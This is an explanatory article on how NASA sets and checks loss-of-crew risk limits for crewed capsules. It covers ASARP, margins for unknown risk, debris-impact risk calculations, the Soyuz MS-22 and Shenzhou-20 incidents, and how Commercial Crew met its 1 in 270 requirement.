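Under the second volume of NASA's *System Safety Handbook* (2014), a system is adequately safe only if it meets the minimum tolerable level of safety and is as safe as reasonably practicable (ASARP). A design is ASARP if making it any safer would require a disproportionate sacrifice in cost, schedule or technical performance. The ASARP test has no numerical threshold because it compares a design only with alternative designs. Dezfuli and colleagues defend the test on ethical grounds, arguing that it is hard to justify accepting a level of risk that the program could easily reduce.

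| | ASARP | Not ASARP |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets the minimum** | Adequately safe | Less safe than it should be; the program can still improve it within its constraints |
| **Misses the minimum** | Inherently unsafe type of system | Unsafe as designed; improvements may or may not be enough |

Orion's estimated risk of 1 in 231 missed the program's limit of 1 in 270 but was better than the threshold of 1 in 150. Whether Orion was adequately safe therefore depended on whether its engineers had passed up practicable improvements, as the panel's critics suspected. NASA needs both tests because a program that only had to meet a numerical threshold could ignore that question.

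ASARP is NASA's version of ALARP, the British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Britain's Health and Safety Executive divides risks into three bands. It treats risks in the highest band as unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances. It tolerates those in the middle band if the people responsible have reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. It considers those in the lowest band broadly acceptable and doesn't usually ask for further reductions.

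Groen's chart has the same shape, with a "safety improvement regime" between the threshold and the goal and an acceptable region below the goal. But NASA also applies ASARP below the goal. A program that reaches 1 in 750 can end its special improvement effort, but it must still look for risks and reduce them where practicable. The difference from Britain is smaller than it looks in the diagrams, because the British legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions also covers small risks.

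A clearer difference is that NASA's minimum level of safety changes over a program's life. It starts at the threshold and tightens towards the goal, so a vehicle that met the minimum on its first flight could later fall short without becoming more dangerous.

A station capsule would probably not fly often enough for this to work. NASA's handbook estimates that a system takes about 125 flights to mature, during which its known risk typically halves. At two flights a year, that would take more than sixty years. By then, a capsule that started with a calculated risk of 1 in 270 would have reached only 1 in 540, short of the goal, even if engineers had found and fixed every significant hazard missing from the original calculation.

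### The safety performance margin

NASA intends its thresholds and goals to apply to a vehicle's actual risk, but a PRA calculates only the known part. The retrospective study of the Shuttle showed that the unknown part can be larger. ASAP raised this problem in its annual report for 2011, and Dezfuli and colleagues agreed that thresholds should account for it.

The safety performance margin is an allowance for unknown and underappreciated risk. Managers subtract it from the tolerable risk, and the calculated risk cannot exceed the remainder. The handbook expresses the margin using the ratio of actual risk to known risk. If the threshold is 0.01 and the ratio is 5, the calculated risk can be at most 0.01 / 5 = 0.002, leaving a margin of 0.008.

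Suppose that a space station capsule's unknown and underappreciated risk is three times its known risk, so that its actual risk is four times the calculated one. To keep the actual risk at or below 1 in 270, NASA could accept a calculated risk of only about 1 in 1,080. A capsule with a calculated risk of 1 in 276, just inside the limit, would have an actual risk of about 1 in 69. The threefold ratio is an illustration, not an estimate for any real capsule.

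The ratio in the illustration is plausible for a new vehicle, since the Shuttle's was between about three and a half and five in its early years. NASA's handbook suggests ratios for several kinds of program, based mostly on past launch vehicles:

| Actual risk ÷ known risk | Historical basis | Calculated risk allowed if actual risk must not exceed 1 in 150 | Calculated risk allowed if actual risk must not exceed 1 in 270 | Actual risk if the calculation gives 1 in 276 |
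|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several systems after 125 flights | 1 in 150 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 276 |
| 2 | Delta | 1 in 300 | 1 in 540 | 1 in 138 |
| 3 | Atlas | 1 in 450 | 1 in 810 | 1 in 92 |
| 4 | None (the illustration above) | 1 in 600 | 1 in 1,080 | 1 in 69 |
| 5 | Shuttle | 1 in 750 | 1 in 1,350 | 1 in 55 |
| 10 | Molniya and Soyuz | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 28 |

The column for 1 in 150 is the fairer test of NASA's policy, because 1 in 150 was the highest risk the agency said it would tolerate. The designers' limit of 1 in 270 is 1.8 times as strict, so it leaves some margin for unknown risk, whether or not NASA intended this. That margin would almost be enough for a program like Delta, which improved on an existing rocket. A program like the Shuttle would need a calculated risk of 1 in 750.

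Choosing the ratio is awkward because it depends on how well NASA or its contractor manages the program. The handbook suggests 2 for a program that is under little time pressure, puts safety ahead of cost and schedule, and uses familiar technology. It suggests 5 for a novel system built under significant time pressure by a hierarchical organization in which cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety. It suggests 10 only if the time pressure is extreme and safety is clearly secondary. Few officials would want to sign a document saying that about their own program, so they will probably tend to choose too low a ratio.

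The method also assumes that unknown risk falls in proportion to known risk. NASA argues that engineers often respond to one hazard with a measure that also protects against others. For example, the in-orbit inspections introduced after the Columbia accident could find damage from space debris as well as from foam. But NASA concedes that a narrow fix would not have this effect. If engineers reduced the calculated risk of the capsule in the illustration to 1 in 1,080 entirely through narrow fixes, its actual risk would still be about 1 in 85, not the 1 in 270 that the margin was supposed to ensure.

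### How the margin can cancel itself out

The handbook's example for a new capsule in low Earth orbit starts from the Shuttle's known risk at its first flight, about 0.02. A study at NASA's Ames Research Center had found that an escape system would save the crew in about 80% of launch accidents, which reduces the risk to 0.004. The handbook doubles this to allow for unknown risk, giving a threshold of 0.008, or 1 in 125.

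It then derives a requirement for the designers by dividing the threshold by the same ratio of 2, which gives a calculated risk of 0.004, or 1 in 250, for the first flight. The goal is half that risk, or 1 in 500. These numbers are fairly close to NASA's actual figures of 1 in 150, 1 in 270 and 1 in 750.

But the ratio has no effect on the requirement, because the handbook multiplies by it to set the threshold and then divides by it to set the requirement. With a ratio of 5, the threshold would be 1 in 50 and the requirement would still be 1 in 250. The designers would have no more work to do, and NASA would tolerate a more dangerous capsule. A margin makes the design safer only if someone first decides how much actual risk to tolerate, without basing that figure on what designers can achieve.

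The example also overstates the benefit of the escape system, which can't help in an accident in orbit or during re-entry. The handbook attributes 23% of the Shuttle's known risk to such accidents and treats them as a minor correction. The escape system would leave all of that 23% in place, so the capsule would keep about 38% of the Shuttle's known risk, not the 20% used in the example, and the threshold would be about 1 in 65. The probabilities that NASA adds up to get 23% actually come to 45% of the total, which would make the threshold about 1 in 45. A new capsule could avoid some of the Shuttle's re-entry hazards, so neither corrected threshold is a forecast. NASA offers the example as a way of thinking and doesn't defend the particular values.

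No crewed program appears to have used the margin to set its requirement. NASA chose 1 in 270 for station flights several years before the 2014 handbook, and it compares that limit directly with the calculated mean. In 2011 Groen described allowances and discount factors as still under debate. The handbook described its new concepts as a vision for perhaps ten years ahead, to be tried out in pilot studies.

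### Who has to prove what

NASA's handbook calls for a program to gather its evidence in a risk-informed safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The case consists of claims, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two. For example, a program might claim that the parachutes will fail on no more than 1 flight in 1,000 and cite drop tests and a fault tree as evidence.

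Dezfuli and colleagues divide the burden of proof between the company that builds the vehicle and the NASA program that manages the contract. The company has to show that its calculated risk is within the requirement, using methods NASA has specified. The program has to show that the requirement is strict enough by justifying the margin for unknown risk. The program then combines the two arguments and submits them to the more senior officials who set the threshold.

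This division is sensible, because a company can hardly be expected to prove how much risk its own analysis has missed. But a company can then meet every requirement in its contract and still deliver a vehicle that is too dangerous. If the calculated risk is 1 in 276 and the actual risk is 1 in 69, the company has met a requirement of 1 in 270, and the fault lies with the NASA program that set the requirement. If the contract has no explicit margin for unknown risk, nobody has to argue that the requirement is strict enough to cover it.

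The handbook requires the company to look for ways the system could fail before arguing that it is safe, because a safety case can easily turn into a search for evidence that the vehicle is safe. An independent team then examines the case for NASA, looks for flaws and rates it acceptable or unacceptable. If the evidence falls short, the two sides negotiate. They may agree on more tests or a design change, but they may also relax the safety requirement.

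The rating doesn't bind the official who decides. Under the handbook, the decision should be "RISC-informed" and not "RISC-based" (RISC is its abbreviation for the safety case). The official could therefore accept a vehicle whose safety case had failed or reject one whose case had passed.

### Risk posture

NASA has since developed these ideas into a draft standard. *Implementing an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Approach to Safety and Mission Success* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2024) describes it. Whoever commissions a mission sets its risk posture, which consists of limits on the risks to safety and to the mission's technical objectives, and the expectation that the mission will be as safe as reasonably practicable (ASARP). The limits are numerical for the most important missions, while ASARP alone may be enough for the least important. In March 2025, NASA published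 *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework*.

The limits must reflect how much risk the mission's stakeholders will tolerate, and they must comply with outside rules, such as those on nuclear safety. They must also be feasible, a test that Constellation's 1 in 1,000 would have failed. But the safety limits should be as strict as practicable, so they should not be written around a weak design. To find the right level, the standard recommends comparing alternative designs before setting the limits.

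Several of the standard's rules make it harder to adjust the argument to fit the results. At the start of each phase, the company and NASA agree what evidence the company will produce, so the company can't later present whatever evidence it has. The company may claim that it is keeping to the risk posture, but not that NASA has adequate assurance of this, because NASA must judge that itself. Independent technical officials must say whether they concur with the case, and one named person then signs to accept the risk.

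The 2024 paper addresses unknown risk as part of ASARP, through generous engineering margins, redundancy and quality control, rather than subtracting a numerical margin from the limit. This avoids having to choose a ratio, but it also means nobody has to state how large they think the unknown risk is.

### A method for finding an ASARP design

ASARP is hard to apply because "disproportionate" is a matter of judgment. Ordinary decision analysis avoids this problem by assigning a value to the crew's lives and choosing the design with the highest expected value. Many at NASA would find this repugnant, and the result depends on the value assigned. Everett (2026), in *An Expected Value Approach to “As Safe as Reasonably Practicable”*, instead proposes calculating, for each design, how highly the crew's lives could be valued before the mission stopped being worthwhile. The design with the highest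 break-even value is ASARP.

In the simplest case, a failed mission also kills the crew. If a successful mission is worth *R*, the system costs *C* and the probability of success is *P*, the highest value of the lives aboard is (*PR* − *C*) / (1 − *P*). Here are three invented capsules for a mission worth $10 billion:

| Capsule | Cost | P(LOC) | Highest value of the lives aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
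| A | $3 billion | 1 in 100 | $690 billion |
| B | $4 billion | 1 in 200 | $1,190 billion |
| C | $7 billion | 1 in 300 | $890 billion |

Everett's method selects capsule B, whereas ordinary decision analysis would select A, the most dangerous, because moving from A to B would cost an extra $1 billion and reduce the expected loss from failed missions and deaths by only about $50 million. Everett cites a US government figure of $13.4 million for a statistical life, which makes a crew of four worth about $54 million.

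Under the 2024 definition, a mission is ASARP if it is the safest way to achieve the objectives within the program's constraints. Capsule C is safer than B, so with a budget of $8 billion it would be the right choice under that definition. Everett considers it an advantage that the new method doesn't require a program to buy as much safety as it can afford, and cites complaints from the nuclear industry that ALARP has led to wasted effort and discouraged innovation. But the method allows a program to turn down a safer vehicle that it could pay for, which is hard to reconcile with NASA's policy of giving safety the highest priority within its constraints.

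The method uses the highest value of the lives aboard only to rank designs, so nobody has to claim that four astronauts are worth $1,190 billion. Whether the risk is tolerable is still decided by the threshold. The method does require a value for the mission, which can change the result. If the mission were worth more than $13 billion instead of $10 billion, the method would select capsule C. Everett acknowledges that the value of discovery is hard to estimate and suggests repeating the calculation over a range of values. Officials would then know when their choice of capsule depended on a guess about the mission's value.

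## Micrometeoroids and orbital debris: the largest item in the estimates

Micrometeoroids and orbital debris (MMOD) have never killed an astronaut, but they are usually the largest single contributor to P(LOC) in NASA's estimates for capsules that stay at the space station. They accounted for 35% of Orion's estimated risk under Constellation. *ASAP still has concerns over Commercial Crew LOC risks* (Bergin, 2017) reported that they also dominated the estimates for the Boeing and SpaceX capsules. In the Shuttle era, they had ranked third, behind launch and landing.

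### Why a docked capsule is at risk

Debris in low orbit can hit a spacecraft at about 15 km/s, and micrometeoroids at more than 70 km/s, according to Squire's *Evaluating Micrometeoroid and Orbital Debris Risk Assessments Using Anomaly Data*. A steel ball 1 mm across weighs about 4 milligrams, but at 10 km/s it carries roughly as much energy as a .22 rifle bullet.

How well a crew can protect itself depends on the size of the particle. Hyde, Lear and Cline's *MMOD Risk to the International Space Station* describes a "protection gap" between particles that shields can stop and objects large enough to avoid.

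| Particle size | Main source of data | Protection at the station |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 mm | Marks on Shuttle windows and radiators, up to 2011 | Most shields stop them |
| 1 to 3 mm | Very little direct measurement | Station modules' best shields stop them; the thinner shields on Soyuz capsules may not |
| 3 mm to 10 cm | Radar samples of the population | The best shields stop aluminum particles up to about 1 cm |
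| Over 10 cm | Tracking of individual objects | The station moves out of the way |

The NASA Orbital Debris Program Office's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) estimates that about 100 million pieces of millimeter-sized debris are in orbit, compared with about 50,000 objects large enough to track.

The expected number of hits is proportional to a spacecraft's exposed area and its time in orbit. SpaceX's first cargo capsule flew to the station 20 times between 2012 and 2020, typically staying about 30 days. Hyde, Christiansen and colleagues (2023), in *SpaceX Dragon Spacecraft Post Flight MMOD Inspection Campaign*, found 315 impact marks on the returned capsules, or about one for every two days docked. At that rate, a capsule docked for 210 days would collect about 105 marks on the same surfaces. The largest particle, about 0.45 mm across, left a crater nearly 5 mm wide in the capsule's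 heat-resistant coating.

A damaged heat shield may cause no trouble until re-entry, when hot gas can get in. The shield can also be hard to inspect. On the cargo Dragon, an unpressurized trunk covered most of the main heat shield until the capsule began its return to Earth. The trunk protected the shield from most particles but also hid any damage.

### From a count of particles to a chance of death

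NASA's analysts start with the flux, the number of particles of a given size that cross a square meter in a year. They take it from the Orbital Debris Engineering Model (ORDEM) for debris and the Meteoroid Engineering Model (MEM) for natural particles. A program called Bumper divides the spacecraft's surface into small panels and calculates which particles can reach each panel, and from what direction.

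The analysts then use ballistic limit equations to determine which of those particles would get through. The equations give the smallest particle that would cause a failure at a given speed (Minow, 2015, *Space Debris*). That size also depends on the particle's density and the angle of impact. Engineers base the equations on tests in which they fire small projectiles at samples of the shield. Most tests reach only about 7 km/s, so computer simulations have to cover the higher speeds.

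For each panel, Bumper multiplies the flux of particles large enough to penetrate it by the panel's area and the time in orbit. The sum over all panels is *N*, the expected number of penetrations. If hits occur independently, the number of penetrations follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ᴺ.

A Soyuz capsule docked at the station's Prichal module provides a real example. Hyde and colleagues expect 0.0845 perforations of the pressure shell in the 5.21 years that Soyuz capsules will have spent there by the end of 2030. For one stay of 210 days, or 0.575 years:

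*N* = 0.0845 × 0.575 / 5.21 = 0.0093

Chance of at least one perforation = 1 − e^(−0.0093) = 0.93%, or about 1 in 108

The last step is to multiply by the chance that a perforation kills someone. That chance depends on the size of the hole, where it is and whether the crew can close a hatch in time. More than a third of the expected perforations at Prichal are in the Soyuz's orbital module. Many of these need not be fatal, because the module is a living compartment that the crew discards before re-entry.

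The station study does not estimate how many perforations would be catastrophic, but NASA has made a comparable estimate for spacesuits. *Comparison of Risk from Orbital Debris and Meteoroid Environment Models* (Hoffman, 2019) estimates that about one suit leak in six is large enough to be catastrophic. If the same fraction of Soyuz perforations were catastrophic, which is only a guess, the chance of losing a crew would be about 1 in 650 per stay. If the fraction were 40%, the risk from this hazard alone would equal NASA's 1 in 270 limit for commercial capsules.

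Even a correct fraction would leave out some of the danger, because a particle can disable the heat shield or cooling system without piercing the pressure shell.

### The worst-measured particles are the most dangerous ones

After Russia added shielding in 2012, the Soyuz orbital module could stop aluminum particles up to about 2.5 mm across at 7 km/s. Because steel is denser, a steel particle of only 1.3 to 1.5 mm can still get through. Particles of dense materials such as steel account for about two thirds of the expected perforations of the station and its Russian vehicles.

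Few instruments measure debris of this size. Shuttle windows and radiators recorded particles up to about 1 mm, but the last Shuttle landed in 2011. The most sensitive radar that NASA uses can detect debris only down to 2 or 3 mm. *ORDEM 4.0* (Matney, Vavrin and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports the greatest uncertainty near 1 mm, where the number of particles also changes very quickly with size.

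Hyde and colleagues think the debris flux could be wrong by a factor of two or more in this range. For the docked Soyuz, halving the flux would lower the chance of a perforation to about 1 in 200, and doubling it would raise the chance to about 1 in 56.

NASA and the Japanese space agency plan to fly a new debris sensor for up to six months in 2027. Its detection area is 0.34 square meters, so at the rate seen on the cargo Dragons, it would record only about two hits from particles of roughly 0.1 mm or more. The flight will test the sensor, but filling the gap in the data would take a much larger detection area or a much longer mission.

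New models can also change the estimates for existing hardware. Hoffman calculated the risk to the same spacesuit with old and new versions of the meteoroid and debris models. The new meteoroid model raised the meteoroid risk by 71%, mainly because the old one had assumed that every meteoroid was only as dense as water. A preliminary version of the new debris model lowered the debris risk by 13%, and the combined risk rose by 11%. NASA has since released another version of the debris model, ORDEM, to include fragments from a Russian anti-satellite test in 2021. The next version will stop treating every piece of debris as a sphere, which could change the estimates again.

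Inspections of returned spacecraft give some support to Bumper's predictions. The marks on the cargo Dragons matched them well. *Orion Artemis I As Flown MMOD Analysis* (Deighton, Christiansen and colleagues, 2023) reports five possible craters in Orion's tiles and two in its windows after Artemis I, the uncrewed lunar flight of 2022. The number of larger craters agreed with the predictions, and inspectors found fewer small ones than expected. The paper concludes that Bumper is highly accurate, but seven craters are weak evidence for that. The Dragon evidence is much stronger, but it concerns particles under half a millimeter, and the Soyuz's shields fail at two or three times that size.

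The evidence on larger particles is less favorable. Squire's team compared predicted and reported failures of tanks and batteries on 73 satellites. Bumper predicted 11.3 failures, but operators reported two. If the prediction were right, the chance of so few would be about 1 in 1,000. The model may overstate the danger, but operators may also have missed some impacts or attributed the resulting failures to other causes. The team also struggled to find out how thick the tank walls were. For one design, changing the assumed thickness from 1.0 to 1.5 mm reduced the predicted failures from 5.0 to 1.9.

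The station's record can't show whether the model is accurate. By April 2025, nobody had found a penetration of a critical part of the station. The model predicts an average of 1.54 penetrations between 1998 and 2030, but even if it is right, there is a 21% chance of none in the entire period.

### How much of the risk is irreducible?

Engineers can't remove the particles, but designers and mission planners can still reduce this risk because they control most of the factors in the calculation other than the flux. The flux also depends partly on human choices, such as Russia's 2021 anti-satellite test, which created at least 1,500 trackable fragments.

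| Measure | Example of the effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More shielding | Added shields on Soyuz and Progress vehicles cut the station's yearly penetration risk from 9.0% to 5.2% | Mass |
| Shorter stay | Docking for 105 days instead of 210 cuts the Soyuz's perforation risk from 0.93% to 0.47% per flight | More launches and landings |
| Sheltered docking port | Progress cargo ships at the station's rear port had half the expected perforations per year of those at the Pirs module | Few such ports |
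| Inspection | Finds damage before re-entry | Useful only if the crew can repair it or return another way |
| Rescue vehicle | Replaces a capsule that is unfit to return | Cost, and a wait in orbit |

Shielding need not be very heavy if engineers put it where perforations are most likely. For Soyuz capsules docked at the Rassvet module, two areas of the orbital module totaling 7.5 square meters account for about 70% of the expected perforations. Covering them with another half-millimeter of aluminum would add about 11 kg, not counting the fasteners. But some parts are difficult to cover, because radiators have to give off heat and windows have to let in light. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024) reports that NASA does not plan to add more shielding to the station or its vehicles, because of cost and technical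 difficulty.

Shortening each stay lowers the debris risk per flight. But a permanently crewed station needs a docked capsule all year, so halving each stay leaves the yearly exposure to debris unchanged and doubles the number of launches and landings. A program could therefore meet its limit for each mission by shortening stays and still lose more crews over time.

The comparison of docking ports is also approximate, because the cargo ships used the two ports in somewhat different years. But a port at the rear of the station has an advantage, since most debris arrives from the front.

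Inspection and rescue can prevent a damaged capsule from killing its crew, though they don't reduce the number of hits. NASA's limits for commercial capsules take such measures into account. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Reiterates Need for Constancy of Purpose*, the limit was 1 in 200 without operational mitigations and 1 in 270 with them, so NASA expected changes in how crews used the vehicle to remove about a quarter of the risk. NASA later gave Crew Dragon credit for inspection in orbit.

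### Soyuz MS-22: a leak from a radiator

On 14 December 2022, coolant began to spray from Soyuz MS-22, the capsule that had brought two Russian cosmonauts and the American astronaut Frank Rubio to the station. The leak continued for hours until no coolant was left. Engineers expected that without it, the cabin would be humid and exceed 40°C on the way home.

The Russian space agency, Roscosmos, announced its finding in January 2023. The Space Review's *Persistent cooperation on the space station* reports that investigators blamed a micrometeoroid about 1 mm across, which had hit a radiator at 7 km/s and pierced a coolant pipe. They ruled out a manufacturing fault. Sergei Krikalev, who ran the agency's human spaceflight programs, said that the particle's speed and direction also ruled out debris. But 7 km/s is an ordinary collision speed for debris, so that conclusion depends on the direction.

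The meteoroid explanation for the Soyuz leak became harder to believe in February 2023, when a docked Progress cargo ship also lost coolant. AP reported that Roscosmos again blamed an external impact. Krikalev had called the first hit extremely unlikely. Two such hits within about two months would be even less likely, and a shared defect would explain both leaks. NASA's program manager for the station accepted the meteoroid explanation for the Soyuz, but in 2024 the agency's inspector general called the strike only "probable".

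Under the station's emergency procedures, astronauts would shelter in their capsule or leave in it, but the procedures didn't cover damage to the capsule. NASA announced that Soyuz MS-22 was unfit for a normal return but still available in an emergency. Engineers moved Rubio's seat into the cargo area of a docked Crew Dragon so that only two people would have to use the Soyuz. With fewer people aboard, its cabin would also stay cooler.

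Soyuz MS-23 arrived without a crew in late February, about ten weeks after the leak, and MS-22 returned to Earth uncrewed in March. The three men came home in MS-23 on 27 September 2023, after 371 days on a mission planned for six months. The inspector general later recommended that NASA write contingency plans for damage to Crew Dragon and Starliner as well, and NASA agreed.

The station study would not count this accident as a penetration, because the particle hit a radiator and left the pressure shell intact, but the damage made the capsule unfit to carry its crew. Soyuz capsules had spent a total of about 33 years docked to the station by the end of 2024. One disabling hit in that time implies a chance of about 1 in 57 per 210-day stay, nearly twice the calculated chance of a perforation at Prichal. A single event is weak evidence for a rate, especially when its cause is in doubt, but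 it suggests that perforations are too narrow a measure of the danger.

### Shenzhou-20: cracks in a window

China had a similar emergency in November 2025. The three astronauts of Shenzhou-20 had spent more than 180 days at the Tiangong space station. During final checks on 5 November, the day before they were due to leave, they noticed a small triangular mark at the edge of a capsule window. Shine's *How China responds to cracks in the window of Shenzhou-20* describes how the crew photographed it from several angles and used the station's robotic arm to take pictures from outside. Engineers on the ground identified cracks that went through the glass.

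The China Manned Space Agency concluded that space debris had most likely hit the window. Engineers decided from the photographs, a design review, simulations and wind tunnel tests that the capsule didn't meet the requirements for a safe return, according to the agency's statement quoted in Universe Today's *Chinese Astronauts Return After a Delay Imposed by Space Junk*.

The crew came home on 14 November in Shenzhou-21, the capsule that had just brought their replacements. This protected the returning crew but put the replacements at some risk because, as Slingshot Aerospace's *Crisis Over* points out, they had no lifeboat for about ten days. China had planned to launch Shenzhou-22 in April 2026, but sent it up without a crew on 25 November, 20 days after the astronauts found the mark.

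China could respond much faster than Russia because it had another spacecraft nearly ready. In 2024, NASA had no such spacecraft, and its inspector general attributed the lack of ready-to-launch vehicles to high costs and a limited budget.

The damaged Shenzhou-20 capsule eventually landed without a crew after 270 days in orbit, David reports. MS-22 had also landed, so the two crews might have survived in their original capsules, but nobody could have known that beforehand. In both cases the damage was visible and the astronauts could wait at a station, but a crew returning from the Moon would have nowhere to wait.

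### John Honeycutt's objection

John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team for Artemis II, questioned the ranking at a briefing in March 2026. NASA's models identify MMOD as the biggest single risk in human spaceflight, but Honeycutt pointed out that the last two disasters had happened "going uphill", apparently meaning the launches of Challenger and Columbia. "Really? Is that the biggest risk to the mission — MMOD?" he asked, as quoted in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*

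The lack of deaths from MMOD is weak evidence against the models. Hyde and colleagues expect 0.66 perforations of Soyuz capsules at the station between 2000 and 2030. If one in six were fatal, the expected number of fatal accidents would be 0.11, and there would be a 90% chance of none. The Shuttle's history is also weak evidence about the risks of capsules. All 135 flights together lasted roughly 1,300 days, about as long as six 210-day stays, and the Shuttle had no launch escape system. A capsule that has an escape system and spends seven months in orbit should have a different main risk.

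Honeycutt's doubt is more convincing for Artemis II, which was a ten-day flight to the Moon and back. Its crew spent little time among the debris in low orbit, so the main reason for ranking MMOD first at the station doesn't apply.

A more general argument for the objection is that the ranking leaves out unknown and underappreciated risk, which was behind both Shuttle accidents. The debris estimate is uncertain mainly because of a number that analysts know they have measured poorly, but launch and re-entry involve many more ways for one part to damage another unexpectedly. If Orion's actual risk from everything except MMOD were four times the calculated figure, a ratio within the range for the early Shuttle, and the MMOD estimate were correct, MMOD's share of the total would fall from 35% to 12%.

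The ranking is a reasonable guide to which known hazards engineers should work on, but a poor reason to spend less on testing rockets and parachutes. The two kinds of accident also overlap. Honeycutt seems to have counted Columbia as a launch accident, but its crew died during re-entry, and a particle in orbit could damage a heat shield and kill a crew the same way.

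## Commercial Crew: how the 1 in 270 requirement was met

Debris also dominated the risk estimates for the two capsules NASA paid for after the Shuttle retired. In September 2014 the agency's Commercial Crew Program signed fixed-price contracts with Boeing for Starliner, worth up to $4.2 billion, and with SpaceX for Crew Dragon, worth up to $2.6 billion. Each company would design, own and operate its capsule and sell NASA rides to the space station. NASA's engineers no longer made the design decisions, so the agency had to express the safety it wanted as requirements, including a P(LOC) of no more than 1 in 270.

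By March 2020 NASA had recorded that both companies met their loss-of-crew requirement. The companies had added shielding and done more parachute tests, but NASA had also changed what the calculation covered.

### One limit for ascent and entry, or two?

The loss-of-crew clause in NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017) limits the mean P(LOC) to 1 in 200 for the whole mission, without counting safety measures carried out by the station, such as inspections of the capsule's heat shield. It also sets a limit of 1 in 500 for ascent and entry combined. The 1 in 270 figure does not appear in the clause.

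Ed Mango, who managed the program in 2011, described the second limit differently in an interview quoted in Boing Boing's *requirements to be a space tax* (2011). He said a capsule had to achieve 1 in 500 for ascent and, independently, 1 in 500 for entry. NASA didn't want a company to argue that an excellent ascent made up for weaker protection during entry. The whole mission had to achieve 1 in 270.

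Separate limits of 1 in 500 for ascent and entry fit badly with the mission limit of 1 in 270, because the two risks add up to 1 in 250 before any risk in orbit is counted. A combined limit of 1 in 500 leaves about 1 in 587 for the time in orbit. But it also permits the trade Mango wanted to prevent, since a company could pair a 1 in 2,000 ascent with a 1 in 667 entry.

The limit applies to ascent and entry combined, at least from 2015 onwards. NASA's 2015 edition of the document has the same wording as the 2017 edition. Mango's interview appeared just before NASA issued the first edition on 8 December 2011, so the limit may have changed after the interview. Mango may also have been thinking of the compliance calculation, in which analysts work out the risks of ascent and entry separately and then add them.

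### From 1 in 270 to 1 in 200

The 1 in 200 limit dates from March 2015, after SpaceX and Boeing had signed their contracts. NASA's *Commercial Crew Transportation Capability (CCtCap) Contract* with SpaceX refers to a November 2013 edition of the requirements. NASA's *Boeing Commercial Crew Transportation Capability Contract (CCtCap)* includes its own requirements attachment. According to the 2015 edition's record of changes, NASA revised the loss-of-crew limit to measure "the design robustness to MMOD".

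There are two accounts of what this did to the standard. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2017* describes it as a clarification in which the mission requirement stayed at 1 in 270, with NASA allocating 1 in 200 to the vehicle and leaving the rest to operational mitigations such as inspection in orbit. These mitigations had to remove a risk of about 1 in 771, or about 26% of the vehicle's 1 in 200 risk.

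The other account is in *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. In it, NASA's contracting officer stated that both contracts required 1 in 270 without operational mitigations. If so, the 2015 edition allowed the vehicle itself 35% more risk than the contracts did.

The timing suggests that the change was at least partly a relaxation. NASA updated its debris model in 2014, which made any given limit harder to meet. In 2015 the program began listing loss of crew among its top risks, because it feared that neither company would reach 1 in 270.

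A separate limit for the vehicle also made sense. The 2015 document describes the limit as a standard for the company to manage alone, and neither company controls the station's cameras. If a contract gave SpaceX credit for NASA's inspections, SpaceX could fail because of a NASA decision, or pass with a weaker capsule.

The 1 in 200 limit includes one operational measure, however. If a fault makes the capsule unable to return, analysts assume the crew waits at the station for a rescue mission. NASA had not finalized its rescue plans, so it told analysts to assume a rescue would be 97% to 99% effective and to multiply that figure by the chance of a successful re-entry.

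This assumption strongly affects the result. Suppose that on 1 flight in 200, a capsule's own sensors detect a fault that rules out re-entry. If rescue works 98% of the time, the crew dies on about 1 flight in 10,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 if it works 80% of the time. The high figure may be right, since a crew at the station can usually wait safely, but NASA chose it before it had a rescue plan to base it on.

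The SpaceX contract also let the company negotiate how it would demonstrate compliance. Once NASA approved SpaceX's verification plan, that plan replaced the document's instructions for checking each requirement. NASA therefore set the limit in advance, but not necessarily how the risk would be calculated.

### The panel's warning

In its report for 2017, published in January 2018, ASAP expected neither company to achieve 1 in 500 for ascent and entry. It also thought both would struggle to achieve 1 in 200 for the whole mission without operational mitigations.

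SpaceNews reported that Lisa Colloredo, deputy manager of NASA's Commercial Crew Program, expected Boeing and SpaceX to meet the 1 in 270 requirement or come close. In 2018 both companies said they now met it, but NASA did not record this until August 2019 for Boeing and March 2020 for SpaceX.

ASAP did not want NASA to reject the capsules automatically if they missed the limits. It said the estimates were very uncertain because new vehicles have little test data, and that past experience did not justify treating them as measurements of actual risk. It advised NASA to consider how it had derived the original requirements, including the assumed environment, before deciding whether to accept the risk.

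That advice was sensible because the debris model had changed since NASA set the limit. Comparing an estimate from the new model with a limit set under the old one could make a capsule look worse than Orion even if it was better protected.

The panel thought PRA was most useful for identifying the main sources of risk. These were the same for both capsules: damage from debris while docked, and the parachutes. They had also been the two largest risks for Orion, which suggests that the ranking depended more on the mission than on any one company's design.

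### GAO's review: one metric, several calculations

GAO's auditors examined the program from April 2017 to July 2018. They compared NASA's safety policies with the contracts and asked officials how they would assess loss of crew before certification. They also met with two independent review bodies, including ASAP.

They found that different NASA officials planned to use different limits, debris models and assumptions about operations. The last two columns of this table apply each approach to an invented capsule whose risk from everything except debris is 1 in 400. Debris adds 1 in 1,000 under the old model and 1 in 500 under the new one, and operational mitigations remove 40% of the debris risk.

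| Who calculates | Limit | Debris model | Operational mitigations | Estimate for the invented capsule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification review | 1 in 150 | New | Included | 1 in 270 | Pass |
| Program office | 1 in 270 | Old | Excluded | 1 in 286 | Pass |
| Contracting officer, for Boeing | 1 in 270 | Old | Excluded | 1 in 286 | Pass |
| Contracting officer, for SpaceX | 1 in 270 | New | Excluded | 1 in 222 | Fail |
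| Program's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | New | Excluded | 1 in 222 | Pass |

The hypothetical capsule would meet the terms of Boeing's contract but not SpaceX's. It would also pass the chief safety officer's test with the same estimate that failed under SpaceX's contract.

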